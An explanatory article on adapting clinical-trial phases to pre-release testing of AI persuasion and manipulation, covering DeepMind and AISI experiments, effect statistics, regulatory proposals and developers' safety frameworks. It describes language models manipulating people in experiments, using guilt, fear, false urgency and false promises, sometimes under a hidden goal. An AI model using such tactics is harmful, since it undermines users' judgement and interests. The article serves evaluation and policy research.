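# Staged trials for AI persuasion and manipulation: what clinical-trial methods can and cannot measure before release

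## How drug trials are staged and how AI persuasion is measured

Staged testing of AI persuasion is a proposal to test a language model's influence on people as new drugs are tested, first in small trials, then in larger ones if the small ones raise no alarm, and finally through monitoring after release. In experiments, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, shift people's political opinions, their investment choices and the amounts they give to charity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Companies have started running such studies too, and Google DeepMind published manipulation results in the documents accompanying its Gemini 3 Pro model.

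The comparison with drugs is older than most of these experiments. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether the methods the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide which drugs and medical devices may be sold would suit the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It recommended an approval step before release. Whether that can work for persuasion depends on what each stage of a drug trial does and on what researchers can measure in a conversation.

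### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a person takes a new drug, its developer tests it in the laboratory and on animals. This preclinical work gives a first idea of what the drug does in a living body and what doses are toxic. The developer then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people. The application contains the animal data, manufacturing details and a protocol, which is the written plan for who may take part, how many people are needed, what dose they get and what the researchers will measure. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a review team has 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Grounds for a hold include unreasonable risk to participants and misleading information for volunteers. Holds are rare, and more often the FDA sends comments meant to improve the trial.

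Trials in people then have three phases before approval and a fourth after it. The sizes, lengths and pass rates below come from the FDA.

| Stage | Main question | Typical size and length | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is the drug safe enough to give to a person at all? | No human participants | The FDA allows the first trial or imposes a hold |
| Phase I | How much can the body tolerate, and with what acute side effects? | 20 to 100 people, several months | The developer settles on doses to carry forward or drops the drug; about 70% go on |
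| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients, and what side effects appear? | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | The developer designs a large trial or stops; about 33% go on |
| Phase III | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and at what cost in side effects? | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | The developer applies for approval, and the regulator grants or refuses it; 25 to 30% go on |
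| Phase IV | What turns up in wider use? | Several thousand patients, after approval | The regulator can add warnings, restrict the drug or have it withdrawn |

Each row ends in a gate, a point at which a result allows, delays or stops the next step. Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 70 reach phase II, 23 reach phase III and six or seven get past phase III. Under US regulation, the phases generally follow one another but may overlap (eCFR, *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*).

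The size of a trial limits what it can show. A phase II trial with a few hundred patients is too small to establish that a drug is beneficial. It mainly provides safety data and helps researchers improve the plan for phase III. Most of the safety evidence comes from phase III, because a larger and longer trial is more likely to catch side effects that are uncommon or slow to appear.

Suppose researchers are testing a pill for high blood pressure. Randomisation means assigning patients by chance to the pill or to a control group, so that the two groups are similar in age, diet and everything else, apart from random differences. The control group gets a dummy pill (a placebo) or an existing treatment, and its results show what would have happened without the new drug, since some patients' blood pressure falls anyway. Blinding keeps patients, and often their doctors, from knowing who is taking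 which pill, because people who expect to feel better tend to report that they do.

Researchers also preregister trials, which means they publish the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before the data come in. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a flattering comparison. The plan names an endpoint, the outcome by which the researchers will judge the drug. For the pill, that might be strokes over five years. If five years is too long to wait, they may instead measure blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint, an early or easy measure that takes the place of the harm that matters. Large or risky trials also have a safety monitoring board, a group of experts independent of the sponsor who review the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. They watch for adverse events, meaning any harm during or after treatment, whether or not the drug caused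 it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the harm in each

Persuasion researchers first have to decide what kind of influence to look for. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) supplied the framework that Google DeepMind used in its later experiments. Following that framework, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion works through evidence and reasons that the person can weigh and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a known bias. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives an example of each from health, in which one model offers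 facts that help someone make a well-informed decision about treatment and another frightens the same person into a decision that damages their health.

Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, counts as a special case of manipulation in this scheme. Coercion and nudging do not, because coercion removes options by force and nudging rearranges them, for example by putting salad at eye level.

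Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as changing minds with reasons that people can inspect, and treats manipulation as separate. That may be closer to ordinary usage, but the broad definition fits the experiments better, because a change in someone's rating on a scale doesn't show whether a good argument or a scare caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the people who changed their minds may have encountered both kinds of influence.

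There are also two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass someone's judgement. On this account, a model that invents a deadline to hurry someone into buying a supplement wrongs them even if they ignore it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is against the person's interests. If the buyer falls for the false deadline but the supplement suits them, there is process harm without outcome harm. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the model's behaviour is what a developer can observe reliably before release.

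Two measurements correspond to the two harms. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. The DeepMind team looked for eight:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- smearing an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

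They calculated the share of responses that contained at least one of these. It was 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instruction. A second language model did the counting. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it matched the human labels on only 57.3% of a set that the team had filled with doubtful cases, so small differences in propensity deserve some caution.

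Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model, compared with a control group. Counting the tactics a model uses does not measure efficacy, and in the DeepMind experiments more tactics often had no greater effect. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says researchers use human participants because an automated test can find persuasive arguments in a model's answers, but how well an argument works depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the setting. The speaker regards randomised trials as the gold standard for measuring how well arguments work.

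High efficacy is a good result in a drug trial, although the drug may also have side effects. In a manipulation trial it is a bad result, and a model would fail if it influenced people too strongly. Most drugs drop out during testing, many of them because they have too little effect.

### One experiment, step by step

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AISI and several universities, is a clear example of the usual design. It reports four preregistered experiments that compared language models with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters.

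In the first, each participant read one of ten statements about British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with a model that argued for the statement, a human who argued for it, or a model that chatted about a non-political subject. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, each a message from the participant and a reply. Afterwards, the participant rated their agreement with the same statement again.

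Participants who have the neutral chat are the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues call this chat an "active control", which can confuse readers who know drug trials, where the term usually means an existing treatment that works. The neutral chat is closer to a placebo, because participants chat with a chatbot and answer the same question twice, but the chatbot doesn't argue for the policy.

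People can report a new opinion on a slider without acting on it, so another of the four experiments measured donations to charity. Participants talked with a model, a professional fundraiser or a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The team also contacted participants again months later and found that most of the change in attitudes had faded.

DeepMind's design differs from this one in ways that affect the results. Its control group read one-sided cards on the same subject. Comparing against these cards measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided written material, whereas comparing against a neutral chat measures the whole effect of being argued with. The actions participants could take also differed. On the public policy questions, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 or £3 to a civic organisation. The researchers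 had invented the organisation, and they explained the set-up in a compulsory debriefing at the end. In the finance version, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform, and in the health version they chose between two fictitious supplements.

### Reading the results

Researchers report such experiments in three main units. The most direct is the percentage-point shift, which is the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of earlier experiments with more than 76,000 participants, describes the same calculation. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 51, the shift is 11 points. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but one of those would have appeared without any persuasion, perhaps because people answer a little differently the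 second time. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary online workers shifted agreement by 4.7 points relative to the control group, and the models shifted it by 8.2 points more than the workers did, or about 13 points in total.

A 13-point shift is an average, which could come from many people moving a little or a few moving a long way. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Of the participants who began opposed to the statement, 48% supported it after talking with a model. In the donation experiment, a point is one penny of the £1 bonus. Participants who talked with the model gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

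When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happened divided by the number to whom it did not. In DeepMind's public policy experiment, 175 of the 1,193 people (14.7%) who talked with a model instructed to manipulate agreed to donate, compared with 147 of the 1,218 (12.1%) who read cards. The odds were 175/1,018, or 0.172, after the conversation and 147/1,071, or 0.137, after the cards, which gives an odds ratio of 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.99 to 1.58. Because that range includes 1, the experiment could not rule out that the conversation made no difference to donations.

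When an outcome is common, an odds ratio above 1 is noticeably larger than the ratio of the probabilities. In the finance experiment, 316 of 644 people (49%) strengthened their original preference after talking with the model when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 99 of 588 (17%) who read cards. The odds ratio is 4.76, but the outcome was about three times as likely.

The results also depend on the cut-offs used to turn ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "strengthened" if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint in the direction the model argued for. A move from 60 to 75 would therefore count as no change, while a move from 49 to 51 would count as a flip.

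The third unit, the standard deviation, measures how widely answers spread around their average. Researchers can divide an effect by it to compare studies that used different scales. DeepMind's participants rated how knowledgeable the model seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. In the health experiment, the average was 2.78 without an instruction to manipulate and 3.32 with one, and the standard deviations were 1.34 and 1.37. The difference of 0.54 is therefore about 0.4 standard deviations. The drawback is that the result depends on how much the participants disagreed to begin with. A 5-point shift in opinion is 0.2 standard deviations in a sample with a standard deviation of 25, but 0.25 in a more uniform sample with a standard deviation of 20.

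### The counterparts

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed counterparts for the approval gate, incident reports, monitoring after sale and withdrawal, all for AI in general. The other pairs in the table match parts of a drug trial with what persuasion researchers already do or could do. "Disputed" marks a pair that a named author contests or that has no settled equivalent in persuasion research. The widest disagreement is over phase III. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies do not translate into persuasion in the real world.

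| In a drug trial | Proposed counterpart for persuasion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The drug, with a fixed formula | A model version with its instructions and settings | Disputed: both can change after the test |
| Preclinical work | Benchmarks and conversations with simulated users | Disputed: Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only in an exchange with a human |
| Dose | Strength of the persuasive behaviour in one conversation | Disputed: no agreed unit |
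| Length of treatment | Exposure: how often and for how long a person meets that behaviour | Disputed: most experiments use one short conversation |
| Phase I | Weak persuasion on harmless subjects in a small group, then stronger | Disputed: research ethics limit how far the strength can rise |
| Phase II | A randomised experiment on one subject | Broadly accepted |
| Phase III | Preregistered experiments with thousands of people, several subjects and several countries | Disputed: Tadepalli denies that the effects carry over |
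| Randomisation | Random assignment to a model or a control | Accepted |
| Control group | A neutral chat, information cards or a human persuader | Accepted, though the choice changes the result |
| Blinding | Hiding the purpose of the study until the debriefing | Disputed: participants can tell a chat from a card |
| Preregistration | The same practice | Accepted |
| Endpoint | A changed rating, a petition signature, a donation | Disputed: each is a surrogate for the feared harm |
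| Safety monitoring board | An ethics committee and a compulsory debriefing | Disputed: neither amounts to independent review of results as they accumulate |
| Approval gate | Permission from a regulator before release | Disputed: the Ada Lovelace Institute itself warns of high costs and a narrow range of risks |
| Adverse event report | Reports of incidents and near misses from developers and users | Disputed: a changed mind is hard to recognise as an injury |
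| Phase IV | Monitoring of the model in ordinary use | Disputed: no settled method for detecting influence |
| Withdrawal from sale | Restricting, suspending or retiring the model | Disputed: copies of a downloadable model stay in use |

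## The case for phased trials as a condition of release

An experiment on persuasion affects what the public gets only if someone has to act on the result. Supporters of phased trials would require developers to run the experiments before release and let a regulator refuse permission based on the results. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) calls this approval regulation, and "frontier" in its title means the most capable models. The essay is a preliminary draft by a Harvard political scientist who has also written a book on the FDA.

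Approval regulation in this sense needs both the experiments and the veto. A licence that requires only a fee or a form produces no evidence, and if testing is compulsory but the regulator has no veto, the developer still decides whether to release.

### Why supporters want a gate

A developer earns money from a model only after releasing it, while much of the harm from manipulation falls on users, so the developer has reason to stop testing sooner than users would want. In Carpenter's account, a regulator's veto changes this, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm needs to convince itself, and the firm runs more experiments to provide it. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest drugs, so a company that behaves badly in front of the FDA endangers approvals it will need later. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would be in much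 the same position. Carpenter leaves open whether the extra experiments are worth their cost.

Users can't make up for missing tests, because manipulation can be harder to notice than a fault in an ordinary product. Someone whom a chatbot has talked into a bad investment may go on believing that the decision was their own, and if the model did it by weakening their ability to reason, they are also less able to notice what happened. Even a careful user can't detect an average effect from one conversation, because finding it requires comparing groups of people, which no user can do alone.

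A regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale. If it let developers release first and study the effects later, they might be slow to finish the studies, as drug companies often have been. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter cites, looked at 85 studies that companies had committed to run on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 for review. Brown and colleagues, whom Carpenter also cites, found that more than seven in ten commitments and reports for drugs from 2013 to 2016 were late by the end of 2020.

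Testing a model before release also limits how many people are exposed to the risk. Suppose a model leads 2% of the people who ask it about money into a bad purchase. In a trial where 300 participants asked about money, about six would make such a purchase, and the researchers could identify them and remedy the harm. If 10 million people asked the released model about money, about 200,000 would make one, and nobody would have a record of who they were.

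Finally, a gate determines who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to shift that burden to developers, which would greatly change the statistical test in a manipulation trial. For example, DeepMind's result for donations was an odds ratio of 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.58. If the regulator had to prove an effect before stopping the model, the model would pass because the interval includes 1. But it would fail if the developer had to show that the model raises the odds by no more than 30%, because the data are compatible with a rise of 58%.

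The choice of rule also affects how well developers test. If the regulator has to prove harm, developers benefit from small trials, which give wide intervals that are likely to include 1. A wide interval counts against release if the developer has to prove safety, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people. With four times as many participants and the same odds ratio, the interval would have run from about 1.11 to 1.41. This would be clear evidence of an effect, and the model would fail under either rule.

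### The proposal of 2023 and the doubts about it

In December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that a regulator require more tests for riskier and newer AI, as the FDA does for the products it regulates. After a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, the institute compared models like GPT-4 with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It found the models at least as complex and more novel, with risks that could be just as severe.

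Under the proposal, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, the computation that produces a model. The developer would then need approval before release, and the application would have to include an outside audit of the model. In high-risk areas, a company that built a product on the model would need separate approval for the product. The part of the proposal closest to a clinical trial is "sandbox" testing, which the institute also asked regulators to consider. It means trying a model under real-world conditions within set limits.

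The institute itself worried that the regulator would depend on the industry for expertise, as the FDA sometimes does. This danger is smaller in persuasion research than in some other fields because AISI, a government body, already runs large studies of its own.

Carpenter took up the idea a month later and was more doubtful. Drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product, a molecule, and the firm responsible for it. Companies would find it hard to develop or test a drug in secret. Medicine has also spent a century or more describing how drugs injure people, so researchers can count cases of liver damage, for instance, and estimate the risk.

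AI fits these conditions less well. Many companies can make their own versions of a finished model at low cost through low-rank adaptation, which alters the model by training a small set of extra parameters. If each version counts as a new product, the regulator will have too many to inspect and will miss dangerous ones, but if only the original counts, a dangerous version will escape review. The company that offers a model to the public may also not be the one that made it, and a regulator may never hear of a small developer's work.

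Carpenter's other main objection concerns harms that nobody has described yet. In a simple insurance model, the total harm by time *t* is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. The expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by their average cost. For liver damage from a drug, doctors can estimate both. For an AI system that takes over a power grid, which is one of Carpenter's examples, nobody has data on either.

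Persuasion lies between these cases. Thousands of people can have similar conversations with the same model, so researchers can estimate how often it changes a decision, much as they estimate how often a drug causes a rash. They know far less about how much harm those changes cause, because a participant who gives away part of a £1 bonus loses very little. Carpenter's objection is therefore weaker for persuasion than for catastrophes, but defining the product is as difficult as it is for any other risk.

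Carpenter and Ezell (2024) similarly conclude in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it "simplistically", but they expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles. In the solo draft, Carpenter suggests that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as a duty to register models and report harms. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration, although it too lists groundwork that should come first.

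### "Just like an FDA drug"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at cybersecurity tasks, which also made it a hacking risk. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after a process had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The same day Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026).

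The draft order was much weaker than the comparison to the FDA suggested. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked version that let developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for 90 days before launch and ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would have run the tests in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator that must take public comments on its rules and defend its decisions in court. President Trump was due to sign on 21 May but postponed the ceremony that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

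On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some people involved wanted compulsory reviews, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, secured the voluntary version and the shorter period, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

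The order does not mention persuasion. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains why cybersecurity is an easier place to begin: a model either exploits a software vulnerability or fails to. A persuasion test needs human participants, a control group and a decision about how much influence is too much. The article also defends compulsory review, arguing that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

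Within weeks, the government showed it could stop a release anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that to comply, Anthropic had to switch them off for all customers. The models later became available again. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that no one knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only.

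The administration finalised the details of the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one of the exemptions, and Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. On 29 September, the White House issued another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

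Supporters of phased trials got little of what they wanted from this outcome. The government acted as though it had a veto, but it published no experiments that a developer could run to avoid one. In Carpenter's account, firms test more because they know that the decision will depend on evidence. A developer that cannot find out what evidence counts has much less reason to produce it.

### Four phases in hospitals

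Medical researchers have already adapted the phases of a drug trial to AI, though for tools that assist doctors, not for persuasion. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a framework that You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed in 2025.

In phase 1, a hospital tries a clinical AI tool on old patient records, or runs it in "silent mode", where it makes predictions that doctors and patients never see. In phase 2, the tool receives live data, usually still in the background. One such system predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit, and its developers hid the predictions from staff while they improved its accuracy. In phase 3, several departments use the tool, and researchers compare the results with ordinary care. They measure patients' health as well as the tool's accuracy, because an accurate prediction doesn't help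 patients if nobody acts on it. Phase 4 is monitoring, which may lead to correcting or withdrawing the tool.

The framework is advice to hospitals, and a US hospital does not need FDA certification to use an AI model it built itself. The framework still shows that the phases can work for software, at least where the task is narrow and the hospital can check the answer, as it can within hours when a model predicts that a patient will need a bed.

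Silent mode is the hardest part to copy for persuasion. A hospital can check a hidden prediction against what happened to the patient, but a model cannot change the mind of someone who never reads its argument. Researchers can test the model on simulated users, which protects people from harm but doesn't establish how real people would respond. A persuasion trial therefore has to expose people to the model's influence earlier than a hospital exposes patients to a new tool.

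### An illustrative protocol for persuasion

The following illustrative protocol combines the phases of drug trials with methods that persuasion researchers already use. The numbers are round figures to make it concrete. The developer in this example already has a chatbot on the market and wants to replace it with a new model.

| Stage | Question | Participants | Endpoint | Result that stops it |
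|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated users | How often does the model use manipulative tactics? | No people; 10,000 conversations with language models playing users | Propensity, with and without an instruction to manipulate | Without the instruction, the new model uses the tactics clearly more often than the old one |
| 2. Small dose-ranging groups | How strong can the persuasion be before people react badly? | 100 adult volunteers in groups of 20 | Distress, and false beliefs that remain after the debriefing | Serious distress, or a debriefing that fails to correct the false beliefs |
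| 3. Controlled tests by subject area | How far does the model change beliefs and actions? | 3,000 people for each of politics, health and money | Percentage-point shift and a choice with a small real cost, at once and a month later | In any subject, the developer cannot rule out an effect above a limit set in advance |
| 4. Long trial in ordinary use | Does the model harm people who use it as they normally would? | 10,000 volunteers for three months | Spending, changes in opinion and adverse events | An independent board finds more serious harm with the new model than with the old one |
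| 5. Release with surveillance | What turns up among millions of users? | 1% of users, then 10%, then nearly all | Incident reports and regular surveys of users | Serious harm that the developer cannot quickly correct |

Stage 1 is inexpensive to run, and a bad result ends the trial before the model is tested on people. A good result is weaker evidence, because how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds.

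The volunteers in stage 2 discuss something harmless, such as which of two invented holiday resorts is better. Each group faces stronger persuasion than the last, and the researchers check on each group before recruiting the next. The researchers also test the debriefing. If people still believe the model's false claims after hearing that they were false, the researchers would have no way to undo the deception in a larger trial.

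Stage 3 resembles the experiments by AISI and DeepMind. Some participants talk with the new model, some with the old one, and some have a neutral chat. Comparing the two models shows how much influence the new one would add to what people already encounter. The regulator judges each subject separately, so that a weak effect on political opinions cannot make up for a strong one on investments. It could also approve the model with restrictions, such as switching off financial advice if the model failed only on investments.

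In stage 4, volunteers receive either the new model or the old one by random assignment and use it for whatever they like. Nobody tells the model to manipulate them. Since both groups have a chatbot, the trial measures the harm of replacing the old model with the new one and provides little evidence about the harm of having a chatbot at all. A board independent of the developer reviews the results every month and can end the trial early.

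In stage 5, the developer releases the new model gradually and keeps a small random group of users on the old one for comparison. The comparison can last only as long as the developer offers the old model, which may not be long.

### Conditions for the case to hold

The protocol depends on a measurable dose. A drug company can double the milligrams in a pill, but there is no unit for how much pressure a conversation puts on someone. Researchers could try to raise the dose with stronger instructions, more tactics or longer arguments, but the effects may not increase steadily. If they don't, the results from one group in stage 2 give little warning of what will happen to the next.

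The early endpoints also have to be valid. Stage 3 measures a rating on a slider and a choice about a small amount of money, while the feared harms include losing a pension or refusing medical treatment. A regulator can stop the right models at this stage only if models with larger effects on these measures also do more harm later.

Trial results apply to the released product only if it stays the same after approval. The developer could change the model's instructions a week later, or another company could adapt the model for sales calls. The trial would then have tested a version that few people use. A regulator would need to decide which changes require a new trial.

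The last condition is time. If the simulated conversations take one week, the small groups three weeks, the tests by subject six weeks and the trial in ordinary use three months, the developer would wait more than five months before release. The 30 days in the June order would be enough for the simulated conversations and the small groups, but not for the controlled tests. A developer that finishes a better model every few months would have its next model ready before the regulator had decided on the previous one.

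## The cases for doing less before release

Phased trials would delay a new model by five months or more, so their supporters have to show that no quicker method would protect people about as well. Developers could test models against limits they set themselves, as Google DeepMind does. They could also leave persuasion out of their release tests and police how customers use the model, as OpenAI chose to do in 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, argues that drug-style review suits finished products better than the models they are built on. Other critics think requiring trials before release would do more harm than the manipulation it prevented.

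### Developers test against their own limits

Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, each the minimum ability at which a model without safeguards could lead to severe harm. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore change opinions substantially in an experiment and still fall below the level if the company saw no way this could lead to severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

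Because models improve between tests, Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company runs that assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. If the model stays below the critical level, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it crosses the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response. That usually means more safeguards, but they may move the threshold instead if they judge the critical level to be far off. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that release is safe enough, and an internal governance body then decides.

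Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test, for which the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the main comparison, 421 talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read flashcards. On most measures, the models influenced people more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company found no significant difference in how much the two changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and neither model came near the alert threshold.

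The results published in August 2026 were similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports some ability to influence people in one-to-one conversations, with an overall effect below the alert threshold. It also warns that tests may miss some of what a model can do. Three weeks later, the company relied on the same assessment for its next model because it had found no meaningful new capabilities (*Gemini 3.8 Flash*). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted about fifteen pages to manipulation, including a section on independent testing, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation under the company's own framework.

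This record is a good argument for leaving the tests to developers. Google ran experiments with human participants although no US law required it to, and it can change its methods as soon as it finds better ones. A regulator that set a legal limit today would have to guess, because nobody yet knows how large an effect in an experiment has to be before it leads to severe harm.

But the company also chooses the limit, the test and the consequences. The framework gives no number for the manipulation threshold, so outsiders cannot check how far below it a model falls. Frontier Risk's commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* regards the latest version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The company has already changed how it judges another risk, whereas a drug company cannot change the standard for approving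 its own drugs. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it after Google revised the framework. The company said the revised framework was better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may be right.

Two of the framework's other rules would worry a supporter of phased trials. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify a release by pointing to the others. The second rule narrows the conditions for testing again. Meaningful new capabilities were enough to require a new assessment under the 2025 version, but the 2026 version requires one only if Google also believes they could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

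The finding of "no significant difference" is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 30% of people change their minds after talking with the old model. Even with 421 people per model, a study would have only about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 39% with the new one, and it would miss smaller rises more often.

Finally, a company can break a voluntary promise. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments.

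### Rules on use instead of tests

OpenAI used to set its own limit on how persuasive its models could be. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any of these categories after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o's text persuasion just inside "medium", the level below "high".

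In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its framework. The revised framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through the Model Spec (its rules for model behavior), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. A year later, Google still cited this revision in its own framework.

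The first argument for this approach is that the same skill serves good and bad ends. A model that can talk a smoker into quitting could, with different instructions, talk a pensioner into buying worthless shares. A test before release measures the skill, so a strict limit on it would hold back both uses, whereas a rule against fraud affects only the second. Investigators who look at real accounts also see the schemes people attempt, which may be nothing like the ones researchers thought of. And manipulation usually takes time to do damage, so a company has a chance to step in. Google accepts part of this reasoning in its framework, which advises against very costly security measures for manipulative models because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

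Supporters of trials also want monitoring after release, but they doubt that it is enough on its own. A usage rule works best when a customer sets out to deceive other people, and is less effective when a chatbot misleads its own user, who has broken no rule and may not notice anything to report. The company also has nothing to compare its records with unless it keeps a control group.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also leaves out damage spread thinly over many people. If the 200,000 users in the earlier example each lost $500 on a bad purchase that a model led them into, the total would be $100 million. That would be a serious consumer scandal, but it is less than a thousandth of the framework's threshold. OpenAI may be right that such a loss doesn't belong in the same category as engineered pandemics, but that doesn't mean nobody should test for it before release.

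### Products instead of models

Drug regulators approve a drug for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that this makes drug-style review hard to apply. A regulator would have to identify in advance every way the model might do harm, which the report calls a potentially intractable problem. FDA-style review translates most directly to individual applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does what its maker promises.

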